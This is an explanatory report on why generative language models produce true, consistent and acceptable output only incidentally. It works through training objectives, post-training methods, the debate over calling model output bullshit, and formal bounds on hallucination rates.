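# Why generative models are truthful, consistent and socially acceptable only incidentally, and what could enforce these properties

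## What a generative model is trained to do

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution from data and produces new samples from it. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from text and produce text. Other generative models produce images, weather maps or protein structures. People ask language models for facts, advice and working code, and expect the answers to be true, consistent with one another and socially acceptable. But the models are first trained to produce output that resembles their data. Researchers disagree about how far these qualities follow from that goal and what else could secure them.

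### Predicting the next token

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon imitated English using only books. He opened one at random, read until he found a given word, and wrote down the word that followed it. He then repeated the process with that new word. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) reprints his result, which begins "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Neighbouring words fit together, but the whole means nothing. Choosing each word from a longer stretch of context would help, but examples of longer sequences soon become hard to find. When Williamson searched Google for the words "tickled an echidna", he found no page that contained them. A model of English therefore has to estimate probabilities for sequences that nobody has yet written.

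Modern language models do this with tokens, which are short chunks of text such as common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Williamson splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". The model is usually a transformer, a type of neural network with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. It takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token that actually appears in a text gives the probability of the whole text.

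In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of documents and adjust the parameters so that the tokens that really came next get higher probabilities. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

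Here θ stands for the parameters, n for the number of tokens, and the expression after the logarithm sign for the probability that the model gave to token number i after all the tokens before it. Take the sentence "Snow is white." with invented round numbers:

| Token in the text | Probability from the model | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| is | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| white | 0.25 | 1.39 |
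| . | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to about 8.3, an average of 2.07 per token. If a small change in the parameters raises the probability of "white" from 0.25 to 0.50, the average falls to 1.90. Training repeatedly makes changes like this across the whole collection. If the document had said "Snow is black.", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "black", because the formula uses only the model's probabilities and the tokens on the page, not the actual color of snow.

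The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a quarter of the texts that begin "Snow is" continue with "white", the best probability for "white" is 0.25, and a higher value increases the loss. Even a perfect match leaves some loss, equal to the entropy of the data, because text is not fully predictable. Pretraining produces the base model, which Williamson suggests thinking of as a slightly lossy compression of the internet, about as likely to output insults, lies or gibberish as the part of the internet it came from.

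### From a distribution to an answer

Software produces text by feeding the model a prompt, picking one token from the probability distribution the model returns, appending it to the prompt and repeating. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Suppose a model gives "Neil" a probability of 0.80, "Buzz" 0.15 and "Yuri" 0.05. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it outputs "Neil". Plain sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so one answer in five starts with the wrong name.

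Operators can also change the distribution before sampling from it. Temperature, the most common setting, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of "Neil" rises to about 0.96 at T = 0.5 and falls to about 0.59 at T = 2. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, "Buzz" stays in and "Yuri" drops out. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing what a model has learned with what it outputs under one such setting. None of these settings adds information about the Moon. If most of the training text repeats a mistake, greedy decoding will tend to output it every time.

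Shanahan compares the first prompt, about the Moon landing, with two others. The model continues "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", and it completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed with "the Shire". The Moon landing is a fact about the world, the Shire is a place in a novel, and the star is hardly even a fictional object. Readers make these distinctions, but the model computes all three continuations in the same way.

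The same reasoning applies to generative models that don't produce text. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to training examples. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical study of generative AI in science, points out that the output of such a model resembles the training data statistically, and that scientists separately use it to represent something in the world. Training optimizes the resemblance. Some of the resulting errors are easy to spot, such as the six-fingered hands that early image generators drew. Others are harder to spot. AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of molecules, has produced detailed structures where none exist, and medical imaging models have drawn a fracture-like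 line on an unbroken bone. Such errors are called hallucinations, a term that in text refers to plausible false statements presented as fact.

### The stages after pretraining

A base model continues text, which is rarely what a user wants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Post-training covers everything developers do to the parameters after pretraining, and it usually has three parts.

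The first stage uses demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people or, increasingly, by other models. Developers continue training on these with the same cross-entropy loss, but count it only on the answers, so that the model learns to reply to questions rather than predict them. A base model given "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common on the web. After this stage, it replies that the capital is Paris. The model is still imitating text, but from a smaller and much cleaner collection. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for the field, used around 10,000 demonstrations, and Tülu 3 used about a million.

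Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses comparisons between replies instead of example answers. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score. They then have the language model generate replies and adjust its parameters to favour those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In both methods, the training signal now applies to the whole reply and can discourage bad replies as well as encourage good ones. Lambert describes the reward model's score as at best a proxy for what people value, derived from what annotators picked.

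In the newest part of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the reply and return a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a request to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the submitted code on three inputs and gives a reward if all three results are right. Developers sample many answers to each question, adjust the parameters to make the correct ones more likely, and go through the questions repeatedly. In the prime-number example, only the final number affects the reward, so a faulty derivation that ends in 77 receives as much as a sound one. The method also works only for questions with checkable answers. Lambert contrasts the prime-number question with a request to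 explain opportunity cost, where no short program can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

The Allen Institute for AI has documented one such pipeline from end to end, that of its Olmo 3 Think model. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training, most of it on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, and about 9 days for all the post-training. Lambert estimates that reinforcement learning took only about 5% of the computation behind DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model from China, and expects the share of post-training to keep growing. The order of the stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of six open models, lists Apertus 1.5, whose developers ran reinforcement learning before DPO, and a variant of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

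All these stages change the same parameters that pretraining set. Lin argues that post-training changes the distribution itself, and therefore objects to the common picture of a neutral core with a removable safety filter on top. Actual filters, search tools and databases are part of the product around the model.

### Three properties, and two ways of having them

Truthfulness means saying what is true, whereas honesty means saying what one believes. A witness who sincerely misremembers the colour of a car is honest but not truthful. It is disputed whether a language model believes anything, and Shanahan argues that a bare model does not, but its statements can still be compared with the world. A model is logically consistent if its answers don't contradict each other, including its answers to reworded or logically related questions. It is socially acceptable if its outputs and actions follow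 the norms of the people they affect, and good judgement means applying those norms to cases that no rule covers.

A model's output can be truthful, consistent or socially acceptable without being the other two. For example, a man might ask a hospital chatbot about visiting hours, and it might add, correctly, that most patients with his wife's diagnosis die within a year. If he rephrases the question, it might say that most of them live longer. The first answer is true but cruel, and the second contradicts it. A model that blames an epidemic on an ethnic minority, and fits every later answer to that story, is consistent, but what it says is false and vile. An assistant that drafts thank-you notes to two hosts might tell each that hers was the best dinner of the year, when the best was at a third house. Both notes are polite, but they are false and contradict each other.

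A model that was truthful in every answer would also be consistent, because true statements never contradict each other. Consistent answers can still be false, as the epidemic story shows. But a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false, so checking for contradictions can reveal errors even when nobody knows the facts.

A system can have any of these properties either because something enforces it or only incidentally. In programming, a type checker enforces a property by reading each program before it runs and rejecting it if it contains an error such as multiplying a number by a street address. Every program it covers must have the property or be rejected. A programmer who works without a type checker may still be careful, and her customers may complain about crashes, so that 999 of her 1,000 programs would have passed. The property is incidental in her programs because they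 have it only to the extent that it coincides with what she is paid for, and nothing prevents the one program that lacks it from running.

A property can be incidental and still be common, because the word describes where the property comes from. A language model might name the first person on the Moon correctly a million times in a row, but the truth of those answers would still be incidental if it came only from most training text getting the name right. This suggests that we should expect failures where training rewards a false answer, as it can with popular errors.

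Enforcement has limits too. A well-typed program can still calculate the wrong tax, since type checking only catches type errors, and three tests of a Fibonacci function leave every other input untested. A penalty during training is less strict than a type checker, because it makes bad output less likely on questions like those in the training set but does not block any reply once the model is in use. So anyone who claims that a method enforces truth has to specify which outputs it covers and what happens to the ones that fail.

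Some hold that training enforces none of the three properties, and Shanahan's prompts illustrate their case well. Theorists have also proved that some false statements are to be expected even when the training text contains no errors. Williamson holds a rival view of prediction, concluding that a system that predicts very well must have some sort of understanding. He hides a symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook and notes that a reader who follows the geometry can be almost certain what it is. Another group puts much of the blame on tests and rewards that give credit for a guess but none for "I don't know". Some would leave the model as it is and check its output against sources, databases or proof checkers. Rathkopf similarly credits the reliability of scientific models to the workflows that filter their errors. Others want the law to make truthfulness a duty of the companies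 that build and sell these systems.

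## The case that training enforces none of the three properties

Developers trained systems such as ChatGPT to be "plausible, but not necessarily correct", as Lenat and Marcus (2023) put it in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) make the narrower claim that the training objective "neither requires nor certifies causal semantics". A model can reach a low loss even if its "because" and "therefore" don't correspond to real causes, and a low loss is no evidence that they do. Both pairs recommend a remedy. Lenat spent decades building Cyc, which draws conclusions from hand-curated facts and rules, and Chang and Chang propose a format for recording and auditing machine reasoning. Chang and Chang's point about the objective doesn't depend on either remedy.

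### The argument step by step

None of its supporters sets out the whole argument in one place, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower one quantity, the average negative log-probability of the training text.
2. That quantity depends only on the probabilities the model gives and the tokens in the text.
3. The facts, the model's answers to other questions and the feelings of its readers can therefore make a difference only through what people happened to write.
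4. People have written a great deal that is false, that contradicts what others wrote, or that would offend readers in another setting. For some prompts, such text is the most common continuation.
5. For those prompts, a model has a lower loss if it makes the bad continuation likely than if it avoids it.
6. Training enforces a property only if it penalises the model for lacking that property on every output it covers.

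Pretraining therefore does not enforce truthfulness, consistency or social acceptability. A model's output has these properties only to the extent that what people tended to write has them.

Step 3 extends the earlier point about snow. If snow were black but people had written exactly the same texts, training would produce the same model. Shanahan concludes that a bare language model's mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the words it predicts.

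In reality, people mostly write that snow is white because they have seen it. Chang and Chang explain models' correct causal statements in the same way. Many people have explained that a falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows, so a model may write this too. If two quantities rise together and nobody has worked out why, the training text contains only the correlation, and the loss doesn't depend on whether the model treats one as the cause of the other.

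### A popular misconception

Suppose that 100 texts in the training data answer the same question. In 80 of them the answer is a popular misconception, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the other 20 get it right. If we treat each answer as a single token and call the model's probability for the true answer q, the average loss on these texts is

$$L(q) = -0.8\,\ln(1-q) - 0.2\,\ln q$$

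The table gives the loss in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Model | Probability of the misconception | Probability of the truth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the texts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Almost always truthful | 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |

The truthful model has more than seven times the loss of the imitating one. Training would lower the truthful model's probability for the truth to 0.20. Greedy decoding would then produce the misconception every time, and plain sampling would produce the truth one time in five. If 80 of the texts were right instead, the lowest possible loss would again be 0.50, but the same training procedure would produce a model that always gives the correct answer under greedy decoding.

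A model can do better than 0.50 if it can tell the texts apart. Suppose ten of the 20 correct texts are textbooks, and the remaining 90 texts are casual posts, of which ten are correct. A model that recognises textbooks can assign the correct answer a probability of 1 in textbooks and 0.11 in posts, which lowers the average loss to 0.31. So pretraining favours learning which kinds of text are reliable, but it also favours repeating the misconception whenever the prompt looks like a casual post. Such a model might internally represent which answer is true, a possibility researchers have investigated, and still give the wrong answer to a user who writes informally.

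Models also make up false statements rather than repeat popular errors. Lenat and Marcus describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. ChatGPT cited an article that didn't exist, naming a real journal and people who had published in it. Presumably nobody had written that citation before, so the model can't have copied it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023), a review for the Swiss armed forces' procurement agency, explains that a model produces something that sounds plausible when it hasn't seen a prompt continued in the same way often enough to recall the continuation. Theorists have since derived lower bounds on how often this produces false statements.

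### Three authors who never contradict themselves

Consistency needs a separate argument, because logic doesn't depend on the facts. Anyone who accepts that all wugs are blue and that Kim is a wug must accept that Kim is blue, whatever a wug is. Shanahan therefore finds it harder to settle whether language models reason than whether they have beliefs. A theorem prover can follow rules of inference without any access to the world, and we can trust it because each step it computes corresponds to a valid step in the argument. A language model completes patterns, and Shanahan sees no guarantee that a completed pattern will preserve truth from one line to the next.

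The training data can produce contradictions even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors write about a drug. Here p stands for "the drug lowers blood pressure" and q for "the drug prevents strokes". In logic, "p implies q" is false only if p is true and q is false.

| | p | p implies q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author A | yes | yes | yes |
| Author B | yes | no | no |
| Author C | no | yes | no |
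| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author's answers are consistent. A thinks the drug lowers blood pressure and so prevents strokes, B thinks it lowers blood pressure without preventing strokes, and C thinks it does neither but accepts that a drug that lowered blood pressure would prevent strokes. The majority answers contradict each other: the drug lowers blood pressure, if it lowers blood pressure it prevents strokes, and it doesn't prevent strokes. Philosophers who study group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. A model that imitated these authors perfectly, and answered each question in a new chat with greedy decoding, would give the answers in the bottom row.

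The probabilities behind those answers can still be coherent. The model gives p a probability of 2/3, "p implies q" 2/3 and q 1/3, as would a reasonable person who thought each author equally likely to be right. The contradiction appears only when the software turns each probability into a yes or no. Sampling the three answers independently doesn't avoid it, because they still contradict each other with a probability of 13/27, or about 48%.

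Within a single chat, however, the model's earlier answers are part of the prompt. After it has answered yes to p and to "p implies q", only author A's text still fits, so a perfect imitator would also say yes to q. Pretraining thus favours consistency within a conversation, roughly to the extent that authors are consistent within a document.

Sometimes even the probabilities are incoherent, because different people write about different questions. Suppose 90% of the texts about whether the drug lowers blood pressure say it does, 90% of the texts about whether lowering blood pressure prevents strokes say it does, and only 10% of the texts about whether the drug prevents strokes say it does. If one group of consistent people had given all these answers, at most 10% could reject the first claim and at most 10% the second, so at least 80% would have to accept both, and therefore accept that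 the drug prevents strokes. But the model has the lowest loss when it reproduces all three percentages, since each is correct for its own prompts. Rewording a question can have the same effect. Texts that ask whether the drug is safe and texts that ask whether it is dangerous may come from different websites, and the most common answer to both may be yes.

Early models produced many contradictions. Kucharavy and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, with "The capital of France is" and then with "The capital of France is not", and it continued both with "Paris". When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet*, it answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. These examples, from 2023 or earlier, show that a model could have a low loss and still contradict itself. They don't show how often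 newer models do so, since later training can repair some inconsistencies.

### Many kinds of text in one model

Social acceptability depends on the reader and the setting as well as the words. A slur may be acceptable when a literature class quotes it from a historical novel, but unacceptable in a job reference. The training data contains text from both settings and many others, but the loss has no term for the person who will read the output.

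Kucharavy and colleagues point out that large models learn from web crawls that include racist abuse, graphic violence and instructions for committing crimes. Some of that text was a reaction to quite ordinary subjects, so an innocent prompt can lead to it. We can write the probability of a reply as a sum over the kinds of text, r, that the prompt might come from:

$$P(\text{reply}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{reply}\mid r,\text{prompt})$$

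Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night, and that 70% of the texts in the data that start this way are advice columns and 30% are threads on an angry forum. The columns suggest talking to the neighbour, and one thread in ten suggests poisoning the dog. A model that matches the data recommends poison 3% of the time, or 30,000 times if a million people ask. If the user swears in the question, the forum's share might rise to 95%, and the probability of recommending poison to 9.5%. Removing the suggestion would make the model worse at predicting the forum threads and so increase its loss.

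A prompt can also steer the model towards better text. Shanahan describes how developers place hidden lines before the user's question that introduce a clever and knowledgeable assistant and give a few sample answers. Text that begins like this usually continues in a helpful tone. But what the user types is also part of the prompt, and it may steer the model towards worse text.

Some replies are unacceptable even though they are accurate and come from respectable sources. Kucharavy and colleagues mention Marie Heim-Vögtlin, who became a doctor in nineteenth-century Switzerland despite fierce obstacles. An account of her difficulties is valuable as history, but it would be a poor reply to a young woman who asks today what a medical career will demand of her, and even worse as a reason to advise her against one. Recognising this requires judgement about the person asking. Lenat and Marcus want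 a trustworthy system to have an explicit set of ethical principles that everyone it affects can inspect. They admit that people will never fully agree on these principles and that the principles will conflict, as when a doctor must cause pain to put a dislocated shoulder back in place. Pretraining does not provide such a set of principles.

### Is it bullshit?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1986 essay that bullshit differs from lying because a liar attends to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Fisher (2024), in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful. The claim may be true, but the politician neither knows nor cares whether it is.

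Hicks and two co-authors applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. According to Fisher, they count any speaker with no attitude towards the truth as indifferent to it, so a machine without a mind qualifies automatically. They call ChatGPT's output soft bullshit, meaning bullshit produced without any intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. Hard bullshit requires that intention. Fisher agrees with much of this and describes the truths in a model's output as apparently "accidental by-products" of how it works, which is close to what this report means by an incidental property.

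But Fisher thinks the argument skips a step, because a language model without intentions may not be a speaker. Pebbles on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but we don't accuse them of bullshitting, because they aren't speakers. She therefore offers a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a system bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its answer is true. Whether a model bullshits then depends on how it works rather than on its attitudes, and developers can prevent it by adding suitable safeguards.

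Fisher's evidence is two answers ChatGPT gave to the same prompt about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023 it told a detailed story in which he emerged soaked and smiling in front of photographers. In November it replied that there was no record of any such incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its possible answers, though she didn't know what had changed. But the developers might equally have trained the model further until a denial became the likely reply to odd questions about politicians. The answer would then have improved without any assessment of its truth, and by Fisher's own definition the model would still have been bullshitting.

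Users also learn little from the word "bullshit" about how often to expect a falsehood. If output counts as bullshit whenever its producer has no attitude towards the truth, then a mindless model that never made a mistake would produce bullshit too. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to such blanket judgements and asks for memorable terms for specific kinds of bad output or misuse. The argument from the training objective needs no assumption about minds, so the label adds little to it.

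### What the argument leaves open

The premises concern what training guarantees, not what a model can learn. Understanding a text can help a model predict it, as Williamson's hidden symbol suggests. Chang and Chang note that researchers have found structures inside language models that resemble models of the world, along with signs of planning ahead, and claim only that the objective doesn't require or guarantee such things. Kucharavy and colleagues go further and say that generative language models "cannot be factual", but their evidence supports their more cautious rule that nobody should trust a model's statement without verifying it. Shanahan leaves open whether larger models might one day make as few mistakes as a theorem prover, but he doubts that we could fully trust them without taking them apart and finding a mechanism that follows the rules of logic.

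It also matters whether we mean a bare model or a system built around it. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the view, which many readers took from his original article, that chatbots are only next-token predictors and can't have beliefs. He wanted to know when the word "belief" is appropriate, and his answer depends on what the system can do. A simple chatbot can't go and look at a pot to see whether it is full of water. A system that takes in images, retrieves web pages or controls a robot comes closer to finding out, and he thinks talk of its beliefs needs fewer caveats with each addition. Extra inputs are still no guarantee, because, as Shanahan notes, a model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to the kennel.

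The argument needs more changes for post-training, because developers no longer minimise the loss on a general collection of text. Training on demonstrations makes the least difference, since the model then reproduces the beliefs of the people who wrote the answers. In preference training, the model learns from raters' choices instead of from what people wrote. Shanahan imagines a politician called Boris Frump, adored by half the public and detested by the other half. A base model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might produce lavish praise or a crude insult with equal probability. If raters were told to favour neutral answers, the tuned model would say something like "a well-known politician". In his view, the developers have replaced the question of which words are likely to follow with the question of which likely words raters would approve of. Truth and good manners then influence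 the model to the extent that raters notice and prefer them.

The argument fails for questions with verifiable rewards. In the earlier example, where 80 texts out of 100 repeat a misconception, suppose that a program now gives the model a reward of 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one. The average reward is q, the probability that the model gives the true answer. The imitating model gets 0.20 and the truthful one 0.99, so training raises q even though most of the texts are wrong. The claim that no stage of training penalises falsehood is therefore wrong about current models, though it still holds for questions without an answer key. A mistake in the key would also train the model to repeat that mistake.

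Chang and Chang reply that this kind of training inherits the limits of pretraining. The reward indicates which answer the checker accepted but not why it was right, and they cite research in which models appeared to improve even when the rewards were spurious. They conclude that if the underlying mechanism doesn't support reasoning, rewarding its results teaches a model only to imitate success. But they haven't shown that the mechanism doesn't support reasoning, only that the pretraining objective doesn't require it, and they had already conceded that something useful might develop anyway. They also report that researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning merely makes a base model's existing lines of reasoning more likely or extends them.

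Developers could instead address errors in the training data by training only on correct text. Facebook came close to this with Galactica, which, according to Kucharavy and colleagues, it had fine-tuned on factually correct scientific articles and code. Galactica still produced confident falsehoods, and Facebook withdrew it less than 72 hours after its release in November 2022. Even error-free training data would answer only some of the questions people ask, and the model would still have to assign probabilities to answers that aren't in the data.

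## Why false statements arise even from error-free training text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the four researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They prove that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even when every sentence in the training text is true. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both papers also argue that common tests reward guessing, but the proof doesn't depend on that.

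A model can avoid false statements by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting random documents from an error-free collection. A model that matched the true distribution of text exactly would also make none, but it would need an impossibly large collection to learn from. Because of these exceptions, nobody can prove that every language model makes errors. Kalai and colleagues instead prove that a model's error rate depends on how well its probabilities separate true statements from false ones, and on how closely those probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.

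### From generating statements to judging them

The proof covers plausible strings, which are texts that a fluent writer might produce. It divides them into a set V of valid strings, including "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains only valid strings. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ assigns to the strings in E.

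Now suppose we give the model a different task, which is to label strings as valid or not. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can take this test without further training. We label a string valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. If err<sub>iiv</sub> (for "is it valid") is the share of wrong labels, then for every model

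$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the strings above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, one of the 365 possible statements about it is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so we label every date an error. That is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the true half, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

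The proof treats the strings above and below the threshold separately:

- A false string above the threshold gets the wrong label. It makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Above the threshold, the model's error rate is therefore at least twice the rate of wrong labels.
- A true string below the threshold also gets the wrong label. Suppose such strings have a total probability of b in the training distribution. They make up b/2 of the test, because only half of the test is true. The model's own total probability below the threshold is within δ of b. It can't put much of this on true strings, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − |V|/|E| − δ, must go to false strings.

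Adding the two parts gives the theorem. A second version covers prompts and replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid replies for any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous replies for any prompt.

The proof does not depend on transformers or next-token prediction. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular explanation that models make things up because they are "merely autocomplete", and point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. In their view, the errors come from fitting a distribution to the language. The theorem also helps predict which errors to expect, because researchers have studied for decades why classifiers fail. Misspellings follow patterns that a good model can learn, so pretrained models rarely produce them, but no pattern separates the right birthday from the wrong ones. The bound is uninformative when valid replies are at least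 as numerous as plausible errors. This is the case for yes-or-no questions, for which Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem, and probably for many requests for stories or advice.

### Why cross-entropy keeps δ small

A model could avoid errors by having a large δ, which measures one kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, δ is zero if the strings above the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution.

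Minimising cross-entropy pushes δ towards zero. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up 70% of the training distribution, but the model gives them only 60% in total. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor s, and rescale everything to add up to one. Compared with the original model, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta L(s) = -0.7\ln s + \ln(0.4 + 0.6\,s)$$

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and its absolute value is δ. A slightly larger s therefore lowers the loss. The best value is about 1.56, which raises the total to 70% and reduces the loss by 0.02 nats. So a model with a nonzero δ hasn't reached its lowest loss, provided its parameters allow this rescaling.

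Training also penalizes a model that always says "I don't know". If 40% of the answers in the training text are admissions of ignorance and 60% are dates, such a model has a δ of 0.6, and its loss is infinite because it gives the dates zero probability. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem. The model learns how often people say "I don't know", but the loss doesn't make it say so when it lacks the information itself.

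A small δ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every string the same probability would have a δ of zero and be useless. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, though the evidence covers only one model and one kind of question.

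### Facts that appear only once

The most widely quoted part of the theory concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version in 2024 that did not cover prompts or admissions of ignorance. The newer theorem uses the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the total number of training examples.

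A training text might contain 100 statements of birthdays, with 50 about Einstein, 30 about Marie Curie, and one about each of 20 other people. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about people who appear only once, is then 20%. If the statements are read in random order, the last one is about somebody new only if that person appears once. Every statement is equally likely to come last, so the chance of this is 20%. One more statement from the same source should have roughly the same chance of being about somebody new. Alan Turing used this idea to estimate how much of a distribution is missing from a sample. The singleton rate thus estimates how often the model will face a question whose answer was not in its training text. Most of the predicted errors are about people missing from the text, not the 20 who appear once.

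The model in the theorem learns from N examples. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and min|E<sub>c</sub>| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, here 364. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training can't depend on answers that never appear in the data. We can therefore pretend that somebody draws the missing birthdays only after training has finished. Whatever labels the model's probabilities then imply for an unseen person's dates, half of them will be wrong on average.

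For a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound depends heavily on the number of examples:

| Training examples | Subtracted for sample size | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3% | no bound |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% |

With 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. The papers' informal summary, that a singleton rate of 20% leads to at least 20% errors, is close only for very large collections. Calibration alone doesn't force a model's error rate far above the singleton rate. A simple program can memorise every birthday it has seen and, for everyone else, give a random date as often as people in the training text give a date at all. This program is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most 20.1%.

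Real text differs from this setting. People can write a birthday in many ways, and a name may give clues to someone's nationality or age. The theorem also assumes that each person comes up as often in users' questions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails, though the error rate could also be lower, for example if most users asked about Einstein. The theorem does fit the observation that models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is close to zero.

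### Models too simple for the truth

A model can also make errors about things that appear many times in its training text. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind", but a trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases. If it gives "her" probability q and "his" probability 1 − q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q after the first beginning and q after the second. If both beginnings are equally common, its average error rate is 1/2, whatever the value of q and however much text it was trained on. A transformer that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

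Counting letters is a newer example. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 spells the word out first and reliably finds the one D. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a worse model for the task.

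Kalai and colleagues need this second explanation for invented references, like the non-existent article that ChatGPT cited to a physician in Lenat and Marcus's example. Authors want people to notice their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on a personal page, in a CV, in announcements and in other papers' references. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues admit that the theorem about arbitrary facts doesn't explain this. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would, but they don't test the idea.

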